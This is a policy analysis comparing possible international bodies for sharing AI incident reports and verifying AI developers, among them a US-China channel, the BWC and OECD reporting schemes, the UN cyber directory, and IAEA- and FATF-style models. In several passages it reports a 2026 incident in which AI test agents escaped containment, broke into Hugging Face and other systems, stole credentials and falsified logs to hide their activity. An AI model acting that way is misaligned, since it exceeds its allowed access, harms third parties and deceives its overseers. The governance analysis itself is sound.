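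Their reply leaves out the risk of a sincere but false denial. In July 2026, OpenAI's security staff did not know for days that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Beijing had asked about a similar break-in, an American official might have checked with the company and wrongly denied it. Chinese officials would have remembered that the next time they asked. To reduce this risk, the two sides could agree on a standard interim answer that means "we are still checking" and a deadline for the next answer.

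The objection is also weaker for questions than for warnings. A government can send a warning only if it knows that one of its developers has lost control of an agent, but it can ask a question once a victim reports an incident. Victims often notice first, as Hugging Face did. The government that receives the question can then contact the few companies able to build such agents. Bessent's public description of the channel covers only warnings about a country's own models. Adding questions would make the channel useful before either country has a proper reporting law.

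### The seven questions

The table compares the present arrangement with Elmgren and Koh's proposal and with a military host. The entries are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | Treasury and China's trade negotiators | State with CAISI, Foreign Ministry with CAC | The two militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Thin on both sides | Good, if CAISI can spare the staff | Good on weapons, less on commercial models |
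| Authority | High rank, no power to demand incident reports | CAC can compel developers, State and CAISI cannot | Over their own forces |
| Access | Company executives | Developers' technical teams | Their own systems and contractors |
| Independence | Low, because they also fight over tariffs and chips | Low, though further from the trade dispute | Low |
| Reach | Two countries | Two countries | Two countries |
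| Confidentiality | Untested | Untested, and companies may distrust the CAC | Strong secrecy, little habit of sharing |
| Continuity | Depends on Bessent, He and the trade truce | Better, with career staff | Poor in a crisis, active now |

Confidentiality deserves more attention than the published plans give it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A full account of how an agent escaped may describe an unpatched software flaw, like the one OpenAI's agents used in JFrog's software. Sending that account to Beijing could give Chinese intelligence a working attack, and Chinese officials would have the same fear about the NSA. An alert should therefore include which systems an agent has touched and how to detect it, but omit how it got in until the software's maker has released a fix.

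### The July break-in on a Chinese platform: an illustration

The real break-in at Hugging Face gave Washington no reason to call Beijing, so the timeline below is hypothetical. In it, the break-in happens at an imaginary Chinese platform, Elmgren and Koh's hosts are in place, and either side can ask questions. The hours are invented, except that the search at OpenAI takes about a day, as long as it really took from the alert on 19 July to the discovery of the stolen credentials.

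| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The platform's engineers find AI agents stealing credentials and report it to the CAC. The traffic comes from American servers. |
| 3 | CAC specialists doubt that criminals are responsible but cannot rule out an American intelligence agency. |
| 5 | The Foreign Ministry sends the State Department a short form with the time, the kind of system, the server addresses and a question: does any American developer recognise this? |
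| 6 | State acknowledges the form and passes it to CAISI. |
| 8 | CAISI finishes calling the security teams of the developers whose models it tests. State tells Beijing that the search has begun. |
| 32 | OpenAI finds the platform's credentials among files its agents have stored. |
| 34 | State replies that the agents escaped from a company's test, that no person directed them and that OpenAI has shut them down. |
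| 36 | Engineers from CAISI and the CAC discuss which accounts to close. |

Thirty-six hours is shorter than the eight days that passed in July between Hugging Face containing the intrusion and OpenAI explaining it publicly. A caller requesting a conversation on the Defense Telephone Link would have to wait 48 hours.

The weakest point is hour 5, when Chinese officials would have to admit to the government they suspected of ordering a break-in that it had succeeded. In 1999 and 2001 they would not answer the telephone. The search could also fail. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's staff were looking at the right event but had not yet connected it with their own agents. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Engineers who trusted those logs could have told CAISI at hour 20 that nothing was wrong.

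Under a strict reading of the institute's definition, the Foreign Ministry might not have sent the form, because stolen credentials endanger property but do not obviously call for an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo's threshold of unauthorised access by an agent is easier to apply in the middle of the night, and it would produce enough minor cases to keep the staff in practice.

A US-China channel would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal in June. Elmgren and Koh propose a bilateral channel because the two countries lead in AI and a third party would bring its own agenda, though they would allow others to join later. Until then, a government outside the pair would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington or on the company sending its notice to the right address.

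## Small international secretariats that collect voluntary reports

A worldwide scheme could include countries such as Australia, which a US-China channel leaves out. The cheapest kind is a small office at an international organisation that collects and circulates what members choose to send. Three schemes of this kind, all without inspectors or penalties, have track records: the yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, a questionnaire for AI developers run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and a United Nations directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents.

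### The Biological Weapons Convention's yearly returns

The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and nearly 190 states belong to it. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and they widened the exchange in 1991. Each government should send its forms by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year:

- Form A: high-containment laboratories and biological defence research.
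- Form B: outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins.
- Form C: the government's policy on publishing biological research.
- Form E: laws and regulations.
- Form F: past offensive and defensive weapons programmes.
- Form G: vaccine factories.

Members removed Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, in 2011. A speaker at an August 2025 United Nations meeting on the convention said that members had not changed the forms since then, and that they had spent 2012 and 2013 discussing how to get more states to take part.

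The returns go to the Implementation Support Unit, which members created in 2006 within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It began with three staff and gained a fourth post after the 2022 review conference. Around 2020 the convention's budget, which covered meetings as well as salaries, was roughly $1.4 million a year. Some members pay late, and in 2018 members set up a reserve fund because the arrears had put meetings and staff contracts at risk. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the convention's meetings, reported that one of the unit's interns edited the draft report live on screen at the December 2025 talks while delegates argued over it.

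The unit reminds governments of the reporting deadline, runs the website and distributes the reports it receives. It has no mandate to judge whether a report is complete or accurate.

In the early years, only a small minority of Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) members submitted reports. In the mid-2010s about 70 to 80 did each year, a little over 40 percent. The share passed half only in the early 2020s, more than thirty years after reporting began. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists every state that has submitted a report, but outsiders can read a report only if the government that submitted it consents. A minority of governments do, including the United States, Britain and Germany.

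Shearer, Potter and colleagues argue in *BWC confidence-building measures* that low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access limit the value of the returns. These problems reinforce one another. A ministry that knows nobody will study its return has little reason to prepare it well, and a careless return gives analysts little to work with.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked its own specialists why reports are missing or poor. Ioana Puscas (2024) writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* that some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Some governments declare no major changes while their biotechnology industries advance quickly. Others make honest mistakes because officials lack time or ministries don't coordinate.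 These mistakes also do harm, because a report that contradicts public information creates suspicion, which the exchange is meant to reduce.

A state can also lie in its returns. The Soviet Union submitted returns in the late 1980s while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defectors, rather than the returns, exposed the programme. Russia admitted to an offensive programme on Form F in 1992, but the US government has complained ever since that Russian returns do not show what became of it.

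### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD collects reports from companies, not governments. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven large democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring who followed the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that year and launched it on 7 February 2025.

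CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says developers have to describe how they identify risks, as well as their information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and work that advances human and global interests. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name and invites annual updates.

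The OECD does not review or verify the answers, and it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. That makes the framework safe to join, but it also excludes most of what another developer or a government would want to know after an accident. A company can use the form to explain how it handles incidents in general, but not to report a sensitive one.

Thirteen companies committed to report when the OECD launched its reporting framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen eventually did, though Amazon's report appeared at the end of October 2025, more than six months after the first deadline. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and the first round ended with 25.

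In May 2026 the OECD released a shorter version of the questionnaire to attract smaller firms. It has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them, and it covers AI agents. OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it.

By the end of November the second round had produced 35 reports, only about twenty of them from organisations that had promised to report. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that had promised but not yet reported, while Anthropic, which was not on the list of those that had promised, did report. Around two-thirds of the first-round organisations reported again, including Microsoft, OpenAI and, it appears, Google.

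Meta and xAI have not reported in either round, and neither has any Chinese developer. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both. China's absence from the G7 does not explain why its developers have not reported, because the scheme is open to organisations outside the G7, and companies from India, Israel and Romania have used it.

The nationality of the other participants suggests that companies report when their own government asks them to. Nine of the 25 first-round reports came from Japan, whose government had started the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version in Paris, ten French organisations reported. No organisation based in Britain or Italy appears in either round, although both countries belong to the G7. Persuading companies to report therefore seems to be a job for ministers and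 trade associations more than for the OECD's staff.

### What studies of the answers found

The OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Because the companies described their own work, the finding is better evidence of what developers consider good practice than of what they do.

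A summary of another study by UDLAP, a Mexican university, reports more mixed results. Participants said that filling in the form had helped clarify who in their company was responsible for which risk. But some marked questions as not applicable, and the answers were hard to compare. Only about half of the people working in AI in the study knew of the framework, and few of those knew it well. The study recommends tighter guidance, worked examples and a clearer account of how the framework relates to other reporting schemes.

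### The UN directory of cyber contacts

The third scheme requires much less of governments. Each participating government gives the UN the names of a diplomat and a technical official whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) recounts that states had discussed such a list since 2013, agreed to create it in 2022 and launched it on 9 May 2024. By then, 92 of the UN's 193 members had nominated someone. The number reached 116 in February 2025 and was above 120 that October, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

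The UN's disarmament office keeps a password-protected list of state contacts and tests it every six months by emailing everyone on it. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a transcript of a UN session, includes the office's account of the test on 10 December 2024, when 112 states had registered 281 people. Of these, 179 replied within the 48 hours allowed, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. The office's figures do not account for the other 13. Everyone replied in 46 states, only some did in another 46, and nobody did in 20. The office noted that the test was close to Christmas. It sent a diplomatic note to the missions of those who had not replied so that they could correct the entries.

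These failures are useful because a wrong address does little harm in a test, and the office can find it without asking anyone for secret information. In March 2025 the office, UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency also ran a three-hour exercise on a fictional incident, in four sessions to suit different time zones.

The directory still has gaps. Dominioni notes that states had not agreed on a standard message for it, even a voluntary one. Each government decides whether and how to answer, according to the draft design in the United Nations' *Letter from OEWG Chair* (2023). The directory does not include companies, and when some states suggested dedicated private-sector contacts, others, including China and the United States, were wary.

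At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* in July 2026, Vanuatu's delegate said that in a small administration the same handful of officials have to run the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network, regional arrangements and the links between emergency response teams. Argentina's delegate warned that test calls would not be enough, because states would use the directory in an emergency only if they trusted it.

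### What states told UNIDIR about measures for AI

Puscas's report came out of a UNIDIR project on AI and international security, including military uses. She drew up ten possible measures, some with two versions. At a closed workshop in May 2024, she asked a group of states to score each one from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact. The states came from every region, but she cautions that a larger group might have scored the measures differently.

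| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Working-level exchanges on AI safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| A new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A new UN group of experts on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

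An action a government can take alone scored highest for acceptability, and the two lowest-scoring options in this table were new bodies. Puscas attributes the reluctance to create new bodies partly to the difficulty small delegations already have staffing existing talks, and partly to fear of duplication. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

UNIDIR did not choose a coordinator. Puscas suggests that states could begin with a single-purpose measure, such as a mechanism or database for AI incidents, and add to it later. She lists an intergovernmental forum, inside or outside the UN, as one option for hosting exchanges on safety. The expert group would probably sit under the General Assembly. Some participants asked whether the UN should lead, since smaller groups of states had already started their own initiatives. Others replied that rules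 made in small groups would be very hard to extend to everyone else later.

The scores favour giving the work to an office that already exists. They say less about whether governments would send that office anything.

### Participation when nobody checks

The table below sets out the rates. The Biological Weapons Convention figures are approximate.

| Scheme | Who could have taken part | Who did | Share |
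|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons returns, mid-2010s | about 175 states | 70 to 80 | a little over 40% |
| Biological weapons returns, early 2020s | about 185 states | more than 90 | about half |
| Cyber directory, May 2024 | 193 states | 92 | 48% |
| Cyber directory, February 2025 | 193 states | 116 | 60% |
| Cyber test call, December 2024 | 281 registered officials | 179 on time | 64% |
| Hiroshima reports promised for the second round | more than 50 organisations | about 20 by late November 2026 | about 40% |

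A reasonable first guess is that about half of governments will take part in a voluntary scheme with no checks. Participation seems to depend heavily on how much effort it takes. In its first week, the cyber directory reached a participation rate that the biological returns took more than three decades to reach, most likely because a government can nominate two officials in an afternoon, while a return needs answers from the health, defence and agriculture ministries. But signing up is a poor guide to later engagement, as more than a third of the registered officials did not answer a simple email on time.

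The average participation rate also doesn't show which states are missing. Biological returns from a random half of the states would tell the other members a good deal, but states choose whether to report. A government with something to hide can send nothing, or a bland return, and nobody can tell its silence from that of a poor country with no laboratories. The Hiroshima framework has the same weakness. Developers that already publish safety documents can copy much of the material into the form, so their participation adds little. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, about which outsiders know less, have submitted no reports.

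### Habits and contacts

Defenders of voluntary schemes would reply that the main benefit is what officials learn by filling in a form every year. They have to find out which ministry holds the information, and they learn the names of their counterparts abroad. Puscas adds that a voluntary practice can gain political force over time, so that other governments react sternly when a state suddenly abandons it.

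The cyber directory, a modest list of names, is the best support for this view. In 2022 most states were unwilling to back test calls or exercises as separate proposals. Once the directory existed, states accepted the same proposals as ways of making it work. In 2025 they made regular tests and exercises part of the UN's permanent talks on cyber security.

Tonga's delegate offered another example in July 2026. After an attack on the country's health system the previous year, partners with whom Tonga already had relationships helped quickly, and Tonga later named the attackers jointly with Australia and New Zealand. Those relationships came from a decade of work among Pacific response teams, not from the UN directory, so the example is stronger evidence for regular contact than for a global secretariat.

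Voluntary reporting does not always develop into something stronger. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have long discussed better participation in its yearly declarations, but have not changed the forms since 2011. Schemes may develop differently depending on whether a secretariat can check the information they rely on. It can test whether the addresses on a contact list work, but four people in Geneva cannot establish whether a declaration is honest. For AI, this favours starting with contacts and exercises, and treating yearly declarations as background reading.

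### How the three compare

The entries are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | Biological Weapons Convention support unit | OECD's Hiroshima framework | UN cyber directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the convention, does not analyse returns | Strong on AI policy, does not test models | Supplied by the officials on the list |
| Authority | None | None | None |
| Access | What governments send | What organisations are willing to publish | Names and addresses |
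| Independence | Good, though members control a tiny budget | Fair | Good |
| Reach | Nearly 190 states | Four leading US developers, no Chinese ones | More than 120 states, no companies |
| Confidentiality | Good, since governments decide what becomes public | None, by design | Good for the list, little tested for messages |
| Continuity | Good, despite late payments | Depends on each G7 presidency | Good, as part of permanent UN talks |

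### The 2026 break-ins

A yearly report would have come too late to help Hugging Face with the July 2026 break-in. Under the Biological Weapons Convention's schedule, a government would have until April 2027 to report it. The OECD published OpenAI's second report under the Hiroshima AI Process on 2 October, more than two months after OpenAI had explained the incident itself.

The cyber directory could have helped Australia. OpenAI could not have used it directly, since only governments can request a login. But if OpenAI had told an American agency in August that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, an official there could have looked up and written to the Australian technical contact, whose job was to pass on such news. The news should then have reached the national cyber security coordinator in much less than nine days. The *EU Statement* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic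 service (EEAS), describes the directory as a tool for governments that do not know whom to contact. Washington and Canberra have many other links, so the directory would matter more if the next agent enters a ministry in a country with few links to Washington.

OpenAI's email lay unopened for 36 hours, which would still have passed the UN's test because the limit is 48 hours. That is too long when an agent is still moving through other people's systems, so states would need a separate category of urgent message with a shorter limit. Adding AI agents to the existing directory would still cost less than building a new one, and Vanuatu's officials would not have another channel to watch.

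## An international inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

The small secretariats cannot tell an honest return from a false one. People who want an international body with that ability often cite the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as two groups at the 2023 workshop did. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that three founders of OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Such an agency would go beyond confidence-building in the strict sense, because member states would have to let it check them.

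### The bargain behind the agency

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. The United States, which had lost its nuclear monopoly four years earlier, offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 to spread nuclear technology and check that recipients did not use it to make weapons.

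Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* offers this history as a reason for hope, since the two superpowers cooperated while they were rivals. But Washington and Moscow were mostly agreeing to monitor third countries, which is easier than accepting monitoring themselves.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, expanded the bargain. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accepted the IAEA's checks, called safeguards.

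The IAEA can inspect only countries that have agreed to it. Each state signs a safeguards agreement and declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with a plant's books, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. They plan their visits around physical quantities. For example, the agency estimates that a country would need roughly eight kilograms of plutonium to make one bomb, so inspectors schedule visits to notice a loss of that size in time. If the 35-member Board of Governors finds a state in breach, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

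The IAEA employs about 2,500 people. Its regular budget in the mid-2020s was a little over €400 million a year, more than forty times CAISI's, and more than a third of it paid for safeguards. Members also make voluntary contributions for technical help such as cancer treatment and crop research.

The IAEA took forty years to gain its strongest powers:

- 1961: its first safeguards rules covered only small reactors.
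- Early 1970s: members of the treaty without nuclear weapons began to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but inspectors normally saw only agreed points in declared plants.
- 1991: after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting.
- 1993: North Korea refused a special inspection, which the agency had demanded because its samples contradicted the country's declaration.
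- 1997: the board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and sample the environment for traces of nuclear work. It applies only in states that accept it, and more than 140 have.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists the IAEA's remaining weaknesses. States with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies. The agency relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to uncover secret work in Iraq and Iran. A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with little penalty, as North Korea did in 2003.

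The IAEA's choice of whom to inspect is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises offer up some civilian plants voluntarily, and inspectors visit few of them. The safeguards exist mainly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. With AI, most of the worry is about the countries in the lead. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. An agency that closely copied the IAEA would do little inspection in the countries that cause the most concern.

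### Early warning after Chernobyl

The IAEA also relays warnings of nuclear accidents, a smaller job than inspection and much closer to confidence-building. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country whose accident may spread radiation across a border to tell the states at risk immediately, either directly or through the IAEA, and the agency informs the rest. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

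Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, while safeguards took decades. Giving a warning is much less of a burden on a government than accepting an inspection. Hiding an accident was also futile, since any neighbour with a detector would find the radiation. An escaped AI agent also leaves traces in its victim's systems, but the victim may not be able to tell where it came from, as Hugging Face found.

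### What states would get for accepting monitoring

The workshop's scheme copies the IAEA's founding bargain. A state that followed the rules on monitoring and verification would first gain access to shared infrastructure for testing and evaluating models. It would then get access to data, and subsidies to help young companies with their own testing. Shoker and colleagues report that participants hoped this would speed up innovation, especially in safety research, but do not discuss who would own the facilities or pay the subsidies.

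The order is sensible because the agency could close a test facility to a state that stopped cooperating, but it could not take back a dataset. Nuclear suppliers learned a similar lesson in 1974, when India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The workshop doubted that offering data would persuade the United States and China to join, and the same doubt applies to offering testing facilities, since both countries have their own testers. These rewards would appeal more to states that use AI without building it. Many of these states are in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South, and Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that they may suffer a disproportionate share of AI-related fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. They have good reason to join, but their membership would do little to reassure the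 United States about China.

Belfield (2025) suggests a more valuable reward in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced models, and only certified countries could import the latest AI chips. LawAI published a related plan, "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its democratic allies would use their lead in the supply chain to set the rules. Harvard JOLT traces this plan to Eisenhower's speech. Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote it, also took part in the 2023 workshop.

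Access to chips might well persuade China to join, since it cannot freely buy the best ones. The United States would then have to sell chips it now withholds, and it has recently been tightening its restrictions. It does not need the same incentive, because American companies design the chips. It would have to join to learn more about what Chinese developers are doing, and an inspectorate could provide that information only if there were something for it to inspect.

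### Can inspectors count software?

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. It adds that a nuclear inspector does not have to be as capable as the people who run the plant, because a scale gives the same reading whoever uses it, whereas establishing what a model can do requires skills close to those of its developers. An inspectorate would therefore compete with the companies it inspected for the same few hundred people, while paying international civil service salaries.

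Belfield replies that the hardware can be counted. Training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive data centres, and very few companies supply the chips. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could start with usage reports from the largest data centres and also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

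The method assumes, as Belfield states openly, that better models will keep needing much more computing power. His case weakens if algorithms improve sharply or developers learn to spread training across many sites. Shoker and colleagues had already doubted that hardware controls could prevent misuse, because people can adapt existing models cheaply and download open ones.

A second problem is that counting chips helps an inspector find secret training runs, but the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during tests at well-known companies, on computers whose ownership nobody disputed.

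Containment may be easier to inspect than capability. An inspector can check whether a test machine has any physical connection to an outside network without being able to judge how capable its model is. Around 400 scientists called for something similar in October 2026. Such checks have limits, because OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were offline, and an inspector looking at the same software settings would probably have agreed. A rule requiring physical disconnection would leave less to judgement.

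### Private owners and nervous rivals

An article in Fortune (2026) calls nuclear arms control the wrong comparison. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that outsiders could verify, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

The chemical industry is a good answer to the first half of this objection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected private plants since the late 1990s, more than two hundred in a normal year, and large chemical companies supported the treaty that allows these inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares chips, as an ingredient of powerful models, to the chemical weapons precursors that the OPCW controls. Frontier AI involves far fewer firms than the chemical industry, and Belfield thinks governance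 could focus on the five to ten largest.

The fear that inspections would reveal secrets is harder to answer. A chemical inspector learns which substances a plant makes, but an AI inspector who ran thorough tests might learn how the model worked and have a chance to copy it. In the late 1990s, American officials acknowledged that intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to collect information for their own purposes. Chinese officials will remember that, and American officials would be similarly suspicious of Chinese inspectors in San Francisco.

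One way to protect laboratories' secrets is to use checks that reveal very little, such as Belfield's cryptographic challenge. Another is to keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratories altogether. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving contact with companies to each country's own regulators, partly because states with leading laboratories worry about losing their secrets. Even so, it warns that states might try to use a monitoring body to gain access to a rival's technology.

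*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that most analyses stress how poorly the IAEA model fits AI. Researchers who think formal verification is out of reach turn to other tools from nuclear governance, including norms, transparency and confidence-building measures. An inspectorate is therefore an odd choice to coordinate confidence-building measures, because many people propose them specifically for cases where inspection would fail.

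### The calls for an international institution in 2026

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that 22 leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments for common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation, which is close to the first reward on the workshop's list.

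The call's largest request was for UN members to explore a new institution within the UN framework. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crossed a defined capability threshold. The call did not name the thresholds or create an agency.

The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, did not sign at the launch. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, and Britain has the largest national testing institute. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

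The scientists' letter followed on 13 October. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the signatories came from 34 countries and included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their proposal covers only models capable of serious hacking. An international body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it should eventually make public. Developers would at first keep such models "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks, and independent overseers would monitor them.

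This is a more practical starting point than the leaders' institution because it specifies the danger, the rule and the record to keep. The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. But the Act applies in 27 countries, and Australia, where the Medicare portal was, is not one of them.

The Trump administration rejects a global body. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international organisations at "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the administration has been willing to deal with China directly, as the incident channel shows. Its opposition to a global body probably rules out a treaty inspectorate while Trump is in office, since an agency without access to American developers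 would miss most of the models it was meant to inspect.

Chinese institutions have been more receptive to the general idea. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by a group with members from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and several foreign universities, calls for coordinated verification and joint reporting of incidents, though it is not a statement of Chinese government policy. It also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so a global registry opened now would have few national offices to draw on.

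### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

Robert Trager of Oxford University, who co-wrote the workshop proceedings, has spent several years on an alternative. In the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and their regulators. A certified country would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Every country would want certification in order to keep trading, and the organisation could make such bans a condition of certification. States would then have to act together to stop enforcing the rules, whereas usually they have to act together to enforce them.

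Trager (2026) revived the plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He drew on three bodies that set standards and judge governments without inspecting companies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. FATF puts countries with serious failings on a grey or black list. Banks then charge those countries more or stop dealing with them, because they can face enormous fines for mishandling risky customers.

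A body for AI could start the same way, within months. Members might agree to forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, to require outside safety evaluations, and to allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The standards would be public, so checking whether a country had adopted them would mostly mean reading its laws. Trager gives the example of a rule that companies must report AI incidents, a standard the United States would not meet today.

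Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the article, describes the role private companies would play. Firms that rent out computing power would look for breaches in their own systems and report them, as banks do with suspicious payments. Countries that complied would get easier access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals.

FATF's treatment of powerful members is less encouraging. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating on a central rule, that police should be able to find out who really owns a company. FATF did not put the country on either of its lists. The criticism may have had some effect, since Congress later passed an ownership law, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting it on either list.

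Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting them from the rules. Both countries would probably insist on such seats. But a member that can block every decision can also block its own listing, so the AI body would have the same weakness that the veto creates in the nuclear system.

He argues that the body would be worth having even if both stayed out, because their companies need customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea its memory chips. LaForge and Orr make a similar case for countries such as India, Brazil and Japan, which could admit only tested and audited models to their combined markets. The threat to close a market is more believable than the threat to stop exports, because the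 European Union already sets conditions for selling AI, while the Dutch government has so far restricted exports of the machines largely in line with American policy. Britain's brief loss of access to new American models in September showed that Washington can also withhold technology.

Others have borrowed from finance for different purposes. A Brookings article cites the founding of FATF as a precedent for the G7 to make the standards that AI companies have offered enforceable. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the organisation that supervises brokers in the United States.

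### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie paper doubts that any single body could do the work. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members, and divides the task into four functions:

1. to share reliable scientific knowledge of what AI can do;
2. to promote common standards and bring national rules closer together;
3. to spread access to the technology and its benefits;
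4. to protect collective security, including against destabilising uses by states and others.

The four need different members, since a scientific body gains from including everyone and a conversation about an attack in progress should involve very few. Governments have built parts of such a complex since 2024. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, the testing institutes compare their methods, and Washington and Beijing are negotiating their channel. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes this as the normal course. Aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps, and the larger structure came afterwards.

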